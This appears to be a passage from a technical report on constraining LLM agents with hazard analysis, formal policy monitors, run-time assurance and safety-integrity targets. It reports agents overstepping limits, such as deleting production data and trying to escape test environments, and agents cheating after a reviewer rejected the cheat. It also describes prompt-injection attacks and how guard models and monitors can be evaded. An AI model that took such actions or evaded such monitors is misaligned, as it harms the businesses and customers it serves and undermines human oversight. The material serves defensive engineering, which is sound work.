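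Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how likely a system that has run without failures is to keep doing so. Suppose we start by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when m equals n. So after 300,000 clean trials, the odds of another 300,000 are only even, and the retailer's chance of getting through two million refunds without a failure is about 13%.

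A tester with good reasons to expect a low p would get better odds, but those reasons would have to come from outside the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered several, including experience with similar products and the quality of the development process, and found none strong enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

The same arithmetic would apply to a boundary if testing were the only evidence for it. But a refund cap is a short rule with a few inputs, so people can examine how it behaves for every amount. If a language model were the safeguard, Anderson's requirement of smallness would demand the same examination of the model, which nobody can yet do.

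### What the model can contribute

A better model is worth having, but it doesn't put a ceiling on losses. Models are improving quickly, and the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% on the same benchmark means that choosing the right one can prevent most incidents of this kind. According to the notes on Anthropic's safety report, when testers wrote the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18–25% of cases, against 40–48% for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident. Fewer bad proposals also mean fewer refusals and fewer interruptions for staff. But if a company halves its agent's error rate and gives it twice as much work, the number of errors stays the same.

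Models can also judge context that fixed rules miss. If a customer lies about a broken lamp, a refund cap cannot detect it, but a model that reads the whole exchange might notice that the story keeps changing. In the case of the police tip, a boundary that copied Haiku's written instructions word for word would have let the form through, because nobody had thought to prohibit it. A model with better judgement would have seen that inventing evidence about a murder is wrong. Rules alone are therefore not enough for good decisions. But a model can judge only the context it has. In four incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the real internet.

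The most serious alternative to fixed rules is a second model acting as a guard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a guard sits outside the agent, in the same place as a reference monitor, and can recognise dangers that no rule covers. After the October incidents, Anthropic built tooling that blocked every case in its report, which is encouraging, although the company already knew those cases when it ran the test.

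Multiplying the failure rates of the agent and its guard gives the right joint rate only if the guard is no worse on the actions that the agent gets wrong than on others. If so, an agent that proposes something harmful once in 100 runs, with a guard that misses one harmful action in 100, should fail once in 10,000. But the same text may well mislead two language models with similar training, and an attacker who knows about the guard can write for both. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several versions of a program, each written by a different team, in the hope that they would not fail together. Experiments can't confirm independence at very low failure rates without the enormous number of trials that assuming independence was supposed to save. For the agent and its guard, showing a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A guard's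 refusal may also do little to deter other agents. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the same cheat.

How much these doubts matter depends on whether the guard can override the rules. If it can approve actions that the rules prohibit, any weakness in the guard also weakens the limit. If an action needs approval from both, a mistaken approval by the guard can let through only what the rules already allow, and a mistaken refusal can only delay legitimate work. The retailer can then use the guard to assess an $80 refund without relying on it to enforce the $1,000 limit.

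## Turning possible losses into rules

The owner of a boundary can find the right rules through hazard analysis, which engineers use for aircraft and power plants. It starts from unacceptable losses and works back to the actions that could cause them. Setting a limit on each of the agent's tools is quick, but it misses harm caused by a combination of tools.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that suits agents because it looks for accidents in which every component works as designed, as well as those caused by component failures. The PocketOS deletion was partly such an accident, because the token gave the access that Railway had designed it to give, and Railway's server carried out a valid request.

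### The procedure

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method with examples from aviation. Applied to an agent, it comes down to five steps:

1. List the losses. A loss is anything of value that a stakeholder finds it unacceptable to lose, such as money, data or customers' trust.
2. Name the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions. It has to be a state that the designers can control.
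3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning the commands that would cause a hazard, and say in which circumstances they would do so.
4. Turn each one around into a constraint. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation".
5. State what the controller must know to keep to the constraint, and where that information comes from.

For the first step, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies what each stakeholder values and treats the opposite as a possible loss. In its example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room and emails the user's colleagues the reason. The user values privacy, so the loss is a leak of private information. An analysis that looked only for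 attacks could miss this loss, because no attacker is involved.

The third step takes most of the work. According to the handbook, a command can be unsafe in four ways, and the list is provably complete:

- The controller doesn't give the command when it is needed.
- It gives the command when it shouldn't, or with the wrong amount or direction.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
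- It stops too soon or continues too long, which applies only to commands with a duration.

The circumstances matter because nobody would have built a command that was always unsafe. They must describe the real situation, not the controller's beliefs. An entry should therefore say "The agent deletes a volume that holds production data" rather than "The agent deletes a volume that it wrongly believes to be staging". The second version mixes the action with one of its possible causes, and a rule based on it would miss the others. The handbook also forbids leaving out an unsafe action just because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail, as PocketOS's backups did.

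### Rules for the two agents

The retailer's two main possible losses are paying money it doesn't owe and failing to pay a customer it does owe. The command "send a refund" is unsafe if the requester didn't place the order, if the amount exceeds what the customer paid, or if the sum is so large that one mistake would hurt the retailer. Repeating the command is unsafe if the first refund went through but the confirmation got lost. It is also unsafe not to send a refund that the retailer owes.

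Assume that the retailer is small. It adopts four rules:

- No single refund may exceed $500.
- Refunds to all customers together may not exceed $2,000 in any 24 hours.
- The order must belong to the logged-in customer, and the refund may not exceed the part of the price that the retailer hasn't yet refunded.
- A refund above $200 needs a person's approval.

STPA doesn't supply the numbers. The handbook's aircraft example marks the braking times "TBD". The retailer has to choose its numbers by weighing its two losses against each other. A daily cap of $2,000 limits the damage in any one day, but it delays $1,000 of valid claims on a day when honest customers are owed $3,000. The cap also covers cases that the other rules miss, such as a customer who lies about a broken lamp. The handbook provides for constraints of this type, which limit the loss once a hazard has occurred.

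For the operations agent, the losses are customer data that nobody can restore and a service that customers can't use. The agent may not delete production storage or touch backups. It may make a change only if someone has reviewed a plan for it and the change matches the plan.

Each of these rules needs more detail. The ban on touching backups has to cover deleting a volume that contains them, and also shortening the time the company keeps them so that they expire. A plan reviewed on Monday may be wrong by Wednesday if a colleague has changed the same server in between. Requiring a new plan for every restart would make outages last longer, so the company should review standard plans for common repairs in advance.

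Each rule should be traceable to the loss it is meant to prevent and to the place in the software that enforces it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that performs hazard analyses. It derives 21 principles for the analyses the tool writes and 8 for the system around it, each tied to an enforcement point in the code.

### Who supplies each field

A correct rule can still cause an accident if its data are wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose computer had to switch off the thrusters after landing. When the legs unfolded during the descent, their vibration produced a false touchdown signal. The computer switched off the thrusters in the air, and the spacecraft crashed.

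The data used by a rule therefore need the same scrutiny as the rule. The handbook starts with a controller's responsibility, works out what information the controller needs to fulfill it, and then identifies a measurement that can provide that information. For example, a brake controller that has to respond to skids needs to detect when the aircraft is skidding, which it can do from wheel speeds. For agents, the source of the data also matters, because the model writes some of the fields itself, often after reading text from an untrusted source.

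| Rule | Acceptable source | Not acceptable as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per refund | The amount in the call, if the payment request uses the same number | A separate statement that the refund is small |
| $2,000 per 24 hours | The boundary's own record of refunds and its own clock | A running total or date supplied by the model |
| Order ownership and balance | The customer's signed login token and the orders database | A customer number typed in the chat |
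| Approval above $200 | A record in the approval system for this order and amount | A field in the call that says "approved" |
| No deletion of production storage | An inventory that the agent can't edit | The volume's name, or a tag that the agent can change |
| No access to backups | The hosting provider's record of where backups are | The agent's description of its command |
| Reviewed plan | The review system's copy of the exact plan | A plan number or summary written by the model |

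The amount is a special case because the boundary can cap it even though the model writes it. The payment company will act on that number, so if the model writes $80, $80 leaves the account. But the number is not evidence that the retailer owes the customer $80, so the boundary has to check the debt against the orders database.

With a signed token, the login service writes a short record when a customer logs in and adds a digital signature that only it can produce. The record contains the customer's number and perhaps a tier, such as "gold", that carries a higher limit. The model can pass the token on, but if it changes "silver" to "gold", the signature no longer matches. The token should expire soon because the signature shows only who issued the record, which may have since become outdated. The boundary should also take the token from the login session rather than from the tool call, or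 the model could present another customer's token.

An experiment in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between a claim of approval and a record of one. It used a group of agents that assess whether a drug is linked to a health problem. An agent needed a supervisor's approval before requesting official drug-label data. When only the prompt stated this requirement, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. With FORGE, a monitor that looked for the approval in the recorded history of the same agent session, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.

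Some data have no trustworthy source. In another test, Palumbo and colleagues wrote airline rules that depend on the reason a customer gives for cancelling. Such a rule can hold the agent to what the customer said, but it can't establish whether it was true. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools label their outputs. If the data's status is unclear, a tool can use the label "unsure", which makes the system ask a person. They accept that the labels are reliable only if the company trusts whoever wrote the tool.

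### What a rule can refer to

Rules that check each call separately can express the $500 cap and the ban on deleting production storage, but not the $2,000 cap.

Rules over a history need a few more operators. "Once A" is true if A has happened at some point. "B since A" is true if A has happened and B has held at every step after it. A windowed sum adds up a quantity over a recent period, so the daily cap becomes:

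new refund + sum of refunds in the last 24 hours ≤ $2,000

Whether a rule works can depend on its temporal operator, such as "once" or "since". If a rule requires only that a plan was reviewed once, the operations agent can get a harmless plan approved, rewrite it and then run it. Requiring that the plan be unchanged since its review prevents this. Palumbo and colleagues used a similar rule for a coding agent, which could publish its code only after security scans had covered every recent edit. The period over which a rule totals refunds also matters. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can refund $2,000 at 11:50 p.m. and another $2,000 at 12:10 a.m.

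History rules can also compare one call's inputs with an earlier call's results. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a policy language from Google that does this. A rule for a refund might look like this:

`get_order@o . send_refund(amount=PREDICATE(within_balance))`

The agent must first read the order, which the engine stores as `o`. The agent may then send one refund, whose amount must pass a test against `o`. An invented amount larger than the balance fails the test. The engine tracks every position in the pattern that the agent could have reached, along with the stored values, and denies any call that fits none of them.

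To test the rules, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office, travel and banking tasks, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of attacks, compared with 83–87% for a plain list of permitted tools. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, where tasks are longer and the attacks mostly misuse tools that the task needs. Sapien ruled out 64.6% of the 212 attacks there, and the list ruled out 32.4%. Usefulness fell only slightly on AgentDojo, where agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks.

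But the retailer can't adopt Sapien as it stands. A language model writes a new Sapien policy for each task from the user's request, on the assumption that the request is trustworthy. The refund agent's requests come from strangers, and a customer could word one to get a generous policy. The retailer should instead write the patterns itself in advance. It would also need to store the 24-hour total elsewhere, because each Sapien policy covers a single task.

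The third type of rule concerns where data came from. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph and draws an arrow wherever one may have influenced another. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One of them reads:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

This rule denies an action that sends data outside the company if both untrusted text and secret data have influenced it. Two more rules pass the labels along the arrows, so anything that depends on a tainted item is also tainted.

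Applied strictly, this approach would stop the refund agent from issuing any refunds, because every refund starts with a customer's message and is therefore tainted. A more useful rule specifies the allowed source of each input. The order number may come from the customer, but the balance must come from the database.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two kinds of rule on AgentDojo. Their baseline agent, which had the user's request repeated to it as a defence, completed 83.7% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. A strict rule against acting on any tainted context cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent then completed only 33.2% of its tasks. Rules about the origin of individual inputs let 0.9% of attacks succeed and raised task completion to 62.5%, which is still far below the baseline.

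Rules that fit the work closely need not reduce the share of tasks that agents complete correctly. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, Palumbo and colleagues turned an airline's and a retailer's written policies into Datalog, including rules on refunds. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. The agents could read the reason for a refusal and try again. Like David and colleagues' theorem, FORGE's guarantee holds only if the monitor receives accurate facts, which was also the problem with the lander.

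### A contract tested on seven actions

David and colleagues combine several of these forms in what they call an alignment contract. The monitor allows an action only if it passes five checks:

1. Scope: the target is one that the agent may act on.
2. Allowed effects: the contract permits this type of action with these inputs.
3. Forbidden effects: no prohibition applies. A prohibition overrides a permission.
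4. Budget: for each resource, the cost of this action plus the cost of all earlier ones stays within the limit.
5. Disclosure: any data that the action declares it will send may go to that recipient.

For the refund agent, a refund is in scope if the order belongs to the logged-in customer. The contract allows emails, and it allows refunds up to $500 or the order's remaining balance, whichever is lower. Refunds above $200 need an approval record. The contract forbids refunds to any card other than the one used for the order. The budget is $2,000, and order details may go only to the address on the customer's account.

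Suppose that the agent has already refunded $1,700 and now proposes seven actions. All amounts are within the balance of the order concerned.

| Proposed action | Decision | Total refunded |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $80 on the customer's own order | Allow | $1,780 |
| Refund $80 on another customer's order | Deny: scope | $1,780 |
| Refund $300; the model writes that a manager agreed | Deny: no approval record | $1,780 |
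| Refund the same $300 with an approval record | Deny: budget, since the total would be $2,080 | $1,780 |
| Refund $150 to a new card | Deny: forbidden effect | $1,780 |
| Refund $200 on the customer's own order | Allow | $1,980 |
| Email the order history to an outside address | Deny: disclosure | $1,980 |

In the fourth row, the monitor refuses a refund that a manager has approved, because all five checks must pass. To let managers exceed the cap, the retailer has to write that exception into the contract.

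David and colleagues' budgets cover the whole life of the contract, so the agent in the trace could never refund more than its remaining $20. Their machine-checked proof doesn't cover a 24-hour limit, but the argument extends to one easily. The monitor checks the 24-hour total whenever it allows a refund, and between refunds that total can only fall as old refunds drop out of the window.

A retailer that prefers to stay within the proven core can start a new contract each midnight with a budget of $1,000. Any 24 hours overlap at most two such days, so total refunds in that time still can't exceed $2,000, but the monitor will refuse some refunds that the original rule would have allowed.

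Two contracts can also apply at once, for example one for the whole company and one for the agent. The combined contract keeps the narrower scope and the smaller budget, and anything that satisfies it satisfies both. The proof requires costs to be measured the same way in both contracts, so the guarantee doesn't hold if one uses dollars and the other cents.

### What no monitor can enforce

The refund rules don't cover the last unsafe action in the analysis, failing to pay a customer who is owed money. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) explains why a monitor can't prevent this. It considers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can't observe future steps and has to act at a definite moment, so it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules whose violation always shows in a finite sequence of actions and can't be repaired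 by anything that follows. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that spending caps and other access rules that depend on history are safety properties. Letting the program continue after a refusal, as agent monitors do, doesn't enlarge the set of rules a monitor can enforce.

The rule "the refund is eventually paid" is not a safety property, because a monitor can never detect that it has been broken. If the agent hasn't paid by Friday, it could still pay on Saturday, and the same is true on every later day. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

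Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem. "The refund is paid within five days" is a safety property because a violation can be detected on the sixth day, but the monitor can't prevent that violation because it can't stop time from passing. Doshi and colleagues' design has a "mustlist" of required follow-up actions, such as emailing every participant that a meeting has moved. A monitor can refuse all other calls until the emails have been sent, but it can't make a stalled agent send them. For the same reason, an attacker who persuades the refund agent to refuse every refund breaks no rule.

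*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can refuse actions, suppress them, and insert their own. Such a monitor simulates a series of actions until the series as a whole is acceptable, then releases it. It can enforce rules such as "anything the program does must eventually be followed by an audit record" by holding everything back until the record appears. The disposable file layer in *Tether* uses the same idea.

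This trick fails for payments and other actions that need a response from outside. For example, if a monitor only pretends to send an email, no answer will come. It also can't insert an action that requires a key it doesn't have.

Even a monitor that holds the payment key can't fully enforce eventual payment. Ligatti and colleagues show this for a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If there is only one resource, the monitor can hold the program's actions until the program has closed it. With two or more, a well-behaved program may always have one open, so the monitor would never release the actions. A busy shop likewise always has some refund outstanding. If the monitor paid a late refund itself, it might pay a customer whom the agent was about to pay. The practical remedy is a separate daily check that lists approved but unpaid refunds and alerts a person.

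A monitor cannot enforce "the agent means well" because it sees only actions, and an honest agent and a deceptive one can propose exactly the same actions. Secrecy is also difficult to enforce, because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor sees only one run. Schneider points out that mechanisms against leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy. This stricter rule blocks some harmless actions, which helps explain why the agent under the strict rule in Palumbo and colleagues' test completed so few tasks.

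Checking the agent's scripts in advance cannot avoid these limits. Suppose a script runs another program and deletes a backup if that program finishes. Predicting whether the script will attempt the deletion requires determining whether the other program finishes, which no general method can do. A monitor at the point of deletion doesn't need this prediction because it only has to recognise the attempt.

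For both agents, the most worrying gap is a harmful action within the permitted bounds. David and colleagues' contract for web security testing can record which file an agent writes to, but not what it writes. In Tiffany and colleagues' tests, 84% of the attacks that remained possible on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of text rather than the choice of tool. In one case, the agent had to write a walking route into a file, and the attacker wanted to send a student through dangerous construction zones. In another, the agent had to summarise job interviews, and the attacker wanted a rejection to read "strong hire". A rule that limits only tools, files and recipients allows both attacks.

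Tighter rules would have helped with most of the rest. For instance, some policies named a folder when they could have named a single file. Sapien can also use a second model to check something narrow, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. If that model is wrong, a false summary can still get through.

The same problem arises whenever the operations agent makes an authorised edit to a configuration file. Changing a timeout from 30 seconds to 3 could take the service offline, but the monitor would record only an authorised write. If the company knows about the danger, it can add a rule that timeouts must stay above 10 seconds. For dangers the company hasn't thought of, the requirement for a reviewed plan is the only one of the agent's three rules that involves someone who can judge the content, and it works only if the reviewer reads the plan carefully.

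## Deciding how reliable the boundary must be: methods from safety-critical engineering

Once the retailer has written its rules, it has to decide how often it can tolerate a failure to enforce them. Engineers of chemical plants, railways and aircraft have dealt with this question for decades. When the main controller is too complicated to verify, as it often is, they put a second, much simpler device over it and devote most of their verification effort to that device.

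They also try to need that device as rarely as possible. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety systems built from electronics and software, ranks designing out a hazard first, adding guards second and informing users last. This ranking appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), India's unchanged edition of the international report TR 5469. For the refund agent, designing out the hazard might mean building a payment tool that has no field for a new card number. A rule against refunds to new cards is a guard, needed only if the field exists.

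### A simple device over a complex one

A chemical plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them. IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, covers a second system, the safety instrumented system, which acts only when a measurement passes a limit. It then closes a valve or stops a pump. Each safety function typically has a sensor, a logic solver and a final element, according to PR electronics, which makes signal equipment. In a refund boundary, the adapter and the databases it reads are the sensor, the decision engine is the logic solver, and the gateway that holds the payment key is the final element.

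IEC 61511 calls for the safety system to be separate from the ordinary control system, so that a fault that drives the temperature up can't also disable the shutdown. Unless a company has built the ordinary system to the safety standards, it can claim only a less than tenfold reduction in risk from it. The closest equivalent in an agent is a check inside the agent's own loop, on the same server and under the same account. Such a check is worth having, but the retailer shouldn't rely on it for much risk reduction.

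Shutting down is a crude response, and the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, avoids it where possible. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides, describes a complex subsystem that performs well, a simple and highly reliable fallback, and a safety check that switches between them. As Crenshaw (2008) explains, the combination is as safe as the fallback and offers the capabilities of the complex subsystem.

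Sha's example is sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a checker inspects the result. If the result is wrong, a slow program proven correct sorts the list again. The output is then right whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the sorting. David and colleagues' theorem about agents likewise holds for anything the untrusted part might produce.

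Aviation engineers call the idea run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers it as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex functions. A manufacturer that can't show in advance that a complex flight function is safe can instead bound its behaviour in flight. ASTM requires the parts that do the bounding to meet the assurance level that a safety assessment sets, so the scrutiny moves to them. The standard began with drones, and its title still covered only unmanned aircraft when Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues described its revision, but the 2021 title covers aircraft systems in general.

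### One intervention, minute by minute

The hard part of Simplex is deciding when to switch to the simpler, trusted controller. A program can check a sorted list after the sort finishes, but a system that changes over time may be impossible to recover by the time anything looks wrong.

Suppose the cloud operations agent decides how many servers run the company's website. Each server handles 500 requests a second. To save money, the agent has cut the number from 12 to 8, which leaves capacity for 4,000 requests a second. The fallback is a short script that always runs 12 servers. A new server takes four minutes to start, and a monitor checks the traffic once a minute. Judging by the company's records, traffic never grows by more than 150 requests a second in one minute.

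If the monitor leaves the agent in control, its next chance to act is a minute away, and help then takes another four. The agent may therefore stay in control only if the site could survive five minutes of the fastest growth:

traffic now + 5 × 150 ≤ capacity

At 10:00 the traffic is 3,200. Adding 750 gives 3,950, so the agent keeps control. If the agent proposed dropping to seven servers at that moment, the monitor would block the change, because seven servers can handle only 3,500.

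At 10:01 the traffic is 3,340. Adding 750 gives 4,090, which is over the limit, so the monitor withdraws the agent's access to the server controls and starts the script, which orders four more servers. They are ready at 10:05. By then the traffic has reached at most 3,340 + 4 × 150 = 3,940, so the site has stayed within its capacity.

At 10:01, the servers were at 84% of capacity and nothing was visibly wrong. A monitor that waited for an overload would have requested help four minutes too late. TR 5469 gives the general rule that in a system with inertia, the monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still reach a safe state.

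With 12 servers running, the condition holds again easily, but the monitor shouldn't return control to the agent immediately. The agent might cut the same four servers again, and control would keep passing back and forth. A sensible rule would require either an engineer's approval or a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away.

The guarantee depends on the figure of 150, the four-minute start and the hosting provider having servers to rent. A flash sale could invalidate the figure of 150. A more cautious company could allow for 20 minutes of growth instead of five, but then the condition would fail at 10:00 even with 12 servers, and the agent would never be in control. TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too simple and too tight, the complex controller ends up copying the limiter and adds no benefit.

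### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The reliability measure used for grading depends on how often the function has to act. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) classes a function as low-demand if it has to act at most once a year and high-demand if it has to act more often. A third mode, continuous, is for functions that hold equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation.

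The standard limits the chance that the function fails when needed for low demand, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for the other two modes. The low-demand bands below also appear in a guide by the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs.

| Level | Low demand: chance of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
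| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A failure is dangerous if it stops the safety function from acting. If the refund boundary crashes and fails closed, no bad payment gets through, so the crash doesn't count towards the dangerous failure rate. Making the boundary fail closed is therefore the easiest way to lower that rate.

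### A target for the refund boundary

Suppose the refund agent handles 40,000 refunds a year and proposes a payment above the limit in 1 of every 2,000 cases. The boundary checks all 40,000 proposals, but only the 20 it has to refuse are demands. The retailer could estimate the number of demands by testing the agent. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that an agent's rate of unsafe actions can serve as evidence in this kind of analysis. The retailer decides that it can tolerate one payment above the limit getting through in 100 years.

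Twenty demands a year is high-demand mode. There the rate of losses equals the rate of dangerous failures, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains. So the boundary may fail dangerously 0.01 times a year:

0.01 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is about 1.1 in a million per hour, near the strict end of the SIL 1 band. The retailer should specify the number as well as the level, because a SIL 1 function at the loose end of the band would allow a loss about every 11 years. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of no failure in time t is e^(−λt), so even at the target rate of one in 100 years, the chance of at least one failure in the first ten years is about 9.5%.

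Analog Devices, a chip maker, explains that the standard uses an hourly rate in high-demand mode because the chance of failure per demand isn't a useful measure there. A broken part stays broken until someone repairs it. If the first bad payment reveals the fault and the retailer fixes it, each breakdown causes one loss, whether there are 20 demands a year or 200. It is easy to use the wrong column and divide 0.01 losses by 20 demands. The result, 1 failure in 2,000 demands, looks like SIL 3, but the calculation wrongly treats each demand as a fresh chance of failure.

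The figure of 20 therefore only determined the mode and wasn't used in the rest of the calculation. A worse model that made more bad proposals wouldn't change the target, which is reassuring only if somebody notices the first loss. If the retailer compares payments with orders once a year, a single breakdown could let through all 20 bad proposals.

The target applies to the whole chain. Schneider Electric adds up the hourly failure rates of all the parts of a safety function and compares the sum with the limit. Suppose the adapter, the decision engine, the gateway and the store of running totals each have a rate of 0.3 in a million. Their total is 1.2 in a million, which misses the target even though each part would meet it on its own.

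In low-demand mode, the permitted probability of failure is the tolerable loss rate divided by the demand rate. Suppose the cloud operations agent tries to delete production storage once every two years, and the company can accept one such deletion every 1,000 years. The boundary may then fail on 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 of attempts, which is SIL 2. This result depends on the model continuing to behave as well as it did during measurement. After an update or under attack, the agent might try once a week. A company that doesn't want to rely on the model's behavior should set its target in high-demand mode, even if demands have been rare so far.

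### What the failure rate leaves out

These rates suit parts that wear out, such as valves and relays. Most faults in a refund boundary are instead what engineers call systematic failures. A systematic failure follows from its cause every time, and it can be fixed only by changing the design, the procedure or whatever else caused it. According to TR 5469, engineers worried mainly about random breakdowns when safety functions were all hardware, then shifted their focus to mistakes in design and development as software took over.

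The mix-up of cents and dollars is one example. If someone enters the $500 refund cap as 50,000, the boundary is wrong from its first day until somebody corrects the number, so an hourly failure rate describes this error badly. A spare copy of the decision engine would protect the retailer against a broken server but not against this error, because both copies would use the same wrong cap.

Attackers make the rate even less informative. A flaw might affect 1 in 2,000 of the out-of-limit payments the agent proposes by mistake. At 20 mistakes a year, it would cause one loss in a century, which just meets the target. But an attacker who finds the flaw could use it 20 times in an afternoon. The $2,000 daily cap still limits what the attacker can take, provided the flaw doesn't affect the cap too.

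IEC 61508 covers injury, damage to health and the environment and, in some cases, damage to property. It isn't meant for refunds, so a vendor would have to justify calling a product a "SIL 1 refund guard". The retailer can still use the standard's arithmetic to decide how reliable the boundary must be.

The rest of the standard is more useful to borrow. According to a brochure from the engineering company ABB, verifying an integrity level involves checking the failure rate, the architecture (including how many hardware faults the function can tolerate), and the "systematic capability" of every device and of the method engineers used to design the function. Systematic capability depends on how rigorously people worked rather than on a measured rate. IEC 61508 more strongly recommends techniques for specifying, designing, coding and testing software as the integrity level rises.

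The standard also requires an assessment by somebody independent of the project. At SIL 1 this can be another person, while SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. Even an assessment by another person would help with the refund rules. The person who typed 50,000 is likely to read it as $500 again, but a colleague who starts from the hazard analysis might ask what unit the tool uses.

Then there is traceability. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, encourages companies to link each safety requirement to its tests, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026). For the retailer, one such chain would run as follows:

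- Hazard: many small refunds add up to a serious loss.
- Rule: refunds may not exceed $2,000 in any 24 hours.
- Enforcement: the decision engine adds the proposed amount to its own record before the gateway sends anything.
- Tests: with $1,980 already refunded, the boundary allows $20 and refuses $21. If two $20 requests arrive at the same moment, it allows only one.

If the retailer raises the cap to $3,000, the links in the chain show which tests to rewrite. Following the chain in either direction reveals any hazard without a test or test without a hazard. A test that sends a real tool call for $501 through the whole boundary would also have caught the error in cents, because it doesn't rely on the rule author's assumption about the unit.

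### Programs that fail together

Another way to try to make the boundary more reliable is to build two checkers and require both to approve. This assumes that the checkers fail independently. The best-known test of that assumption dates from 1986.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

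Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs did far worse. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 of the million inputs. Program 20, written at Irvine, was right on 99.9% of the million but failed on all 323 of those inputs. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. If a designer had used program 20 to check program 8, the checker would have been wrong on every input where program 8 failed.

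The shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a line in two orders. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these errors.

Knight and Leveson concluded that several versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, but they didn't claim that N-version programming never works. They had tested one application with short programs, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several shared faults. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight &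 Leveson Experiment*. The question is current again because language models have made extra versions easier to produce, and people have started to generate many programs from one specification, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports.

A guard that reviews an agent's actions should be judged by the share of that agent's errors it misses. In the earlier example, the agent and guard each fail once in 100 cases. If the guard comes from the same model family as the agent and misses one in five of the agent's errors, a harmful action gets through once in 500 runs rather than once in 10,000. A retailer can measure this share by showing the guard real errors the agent has made. A guard from another company may do better, but the retailer should still measure it, because programs 8 and 20 also came from different places.

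Even a perfect guard can fail if it shares data with the agent. If both read a customer's balance from the same faulty record, both will approve the same wrong refund. A shared credential is worse, because if one account can both send payments and edit the guard's settings, anyone who steals its key can disable the check and make the payment. TR 5469 says that a company using AI to monitor AI must justify the choice by how independent the two are. It lists ways to make them more diverse, including using different teams, training data, hardware and sensors.

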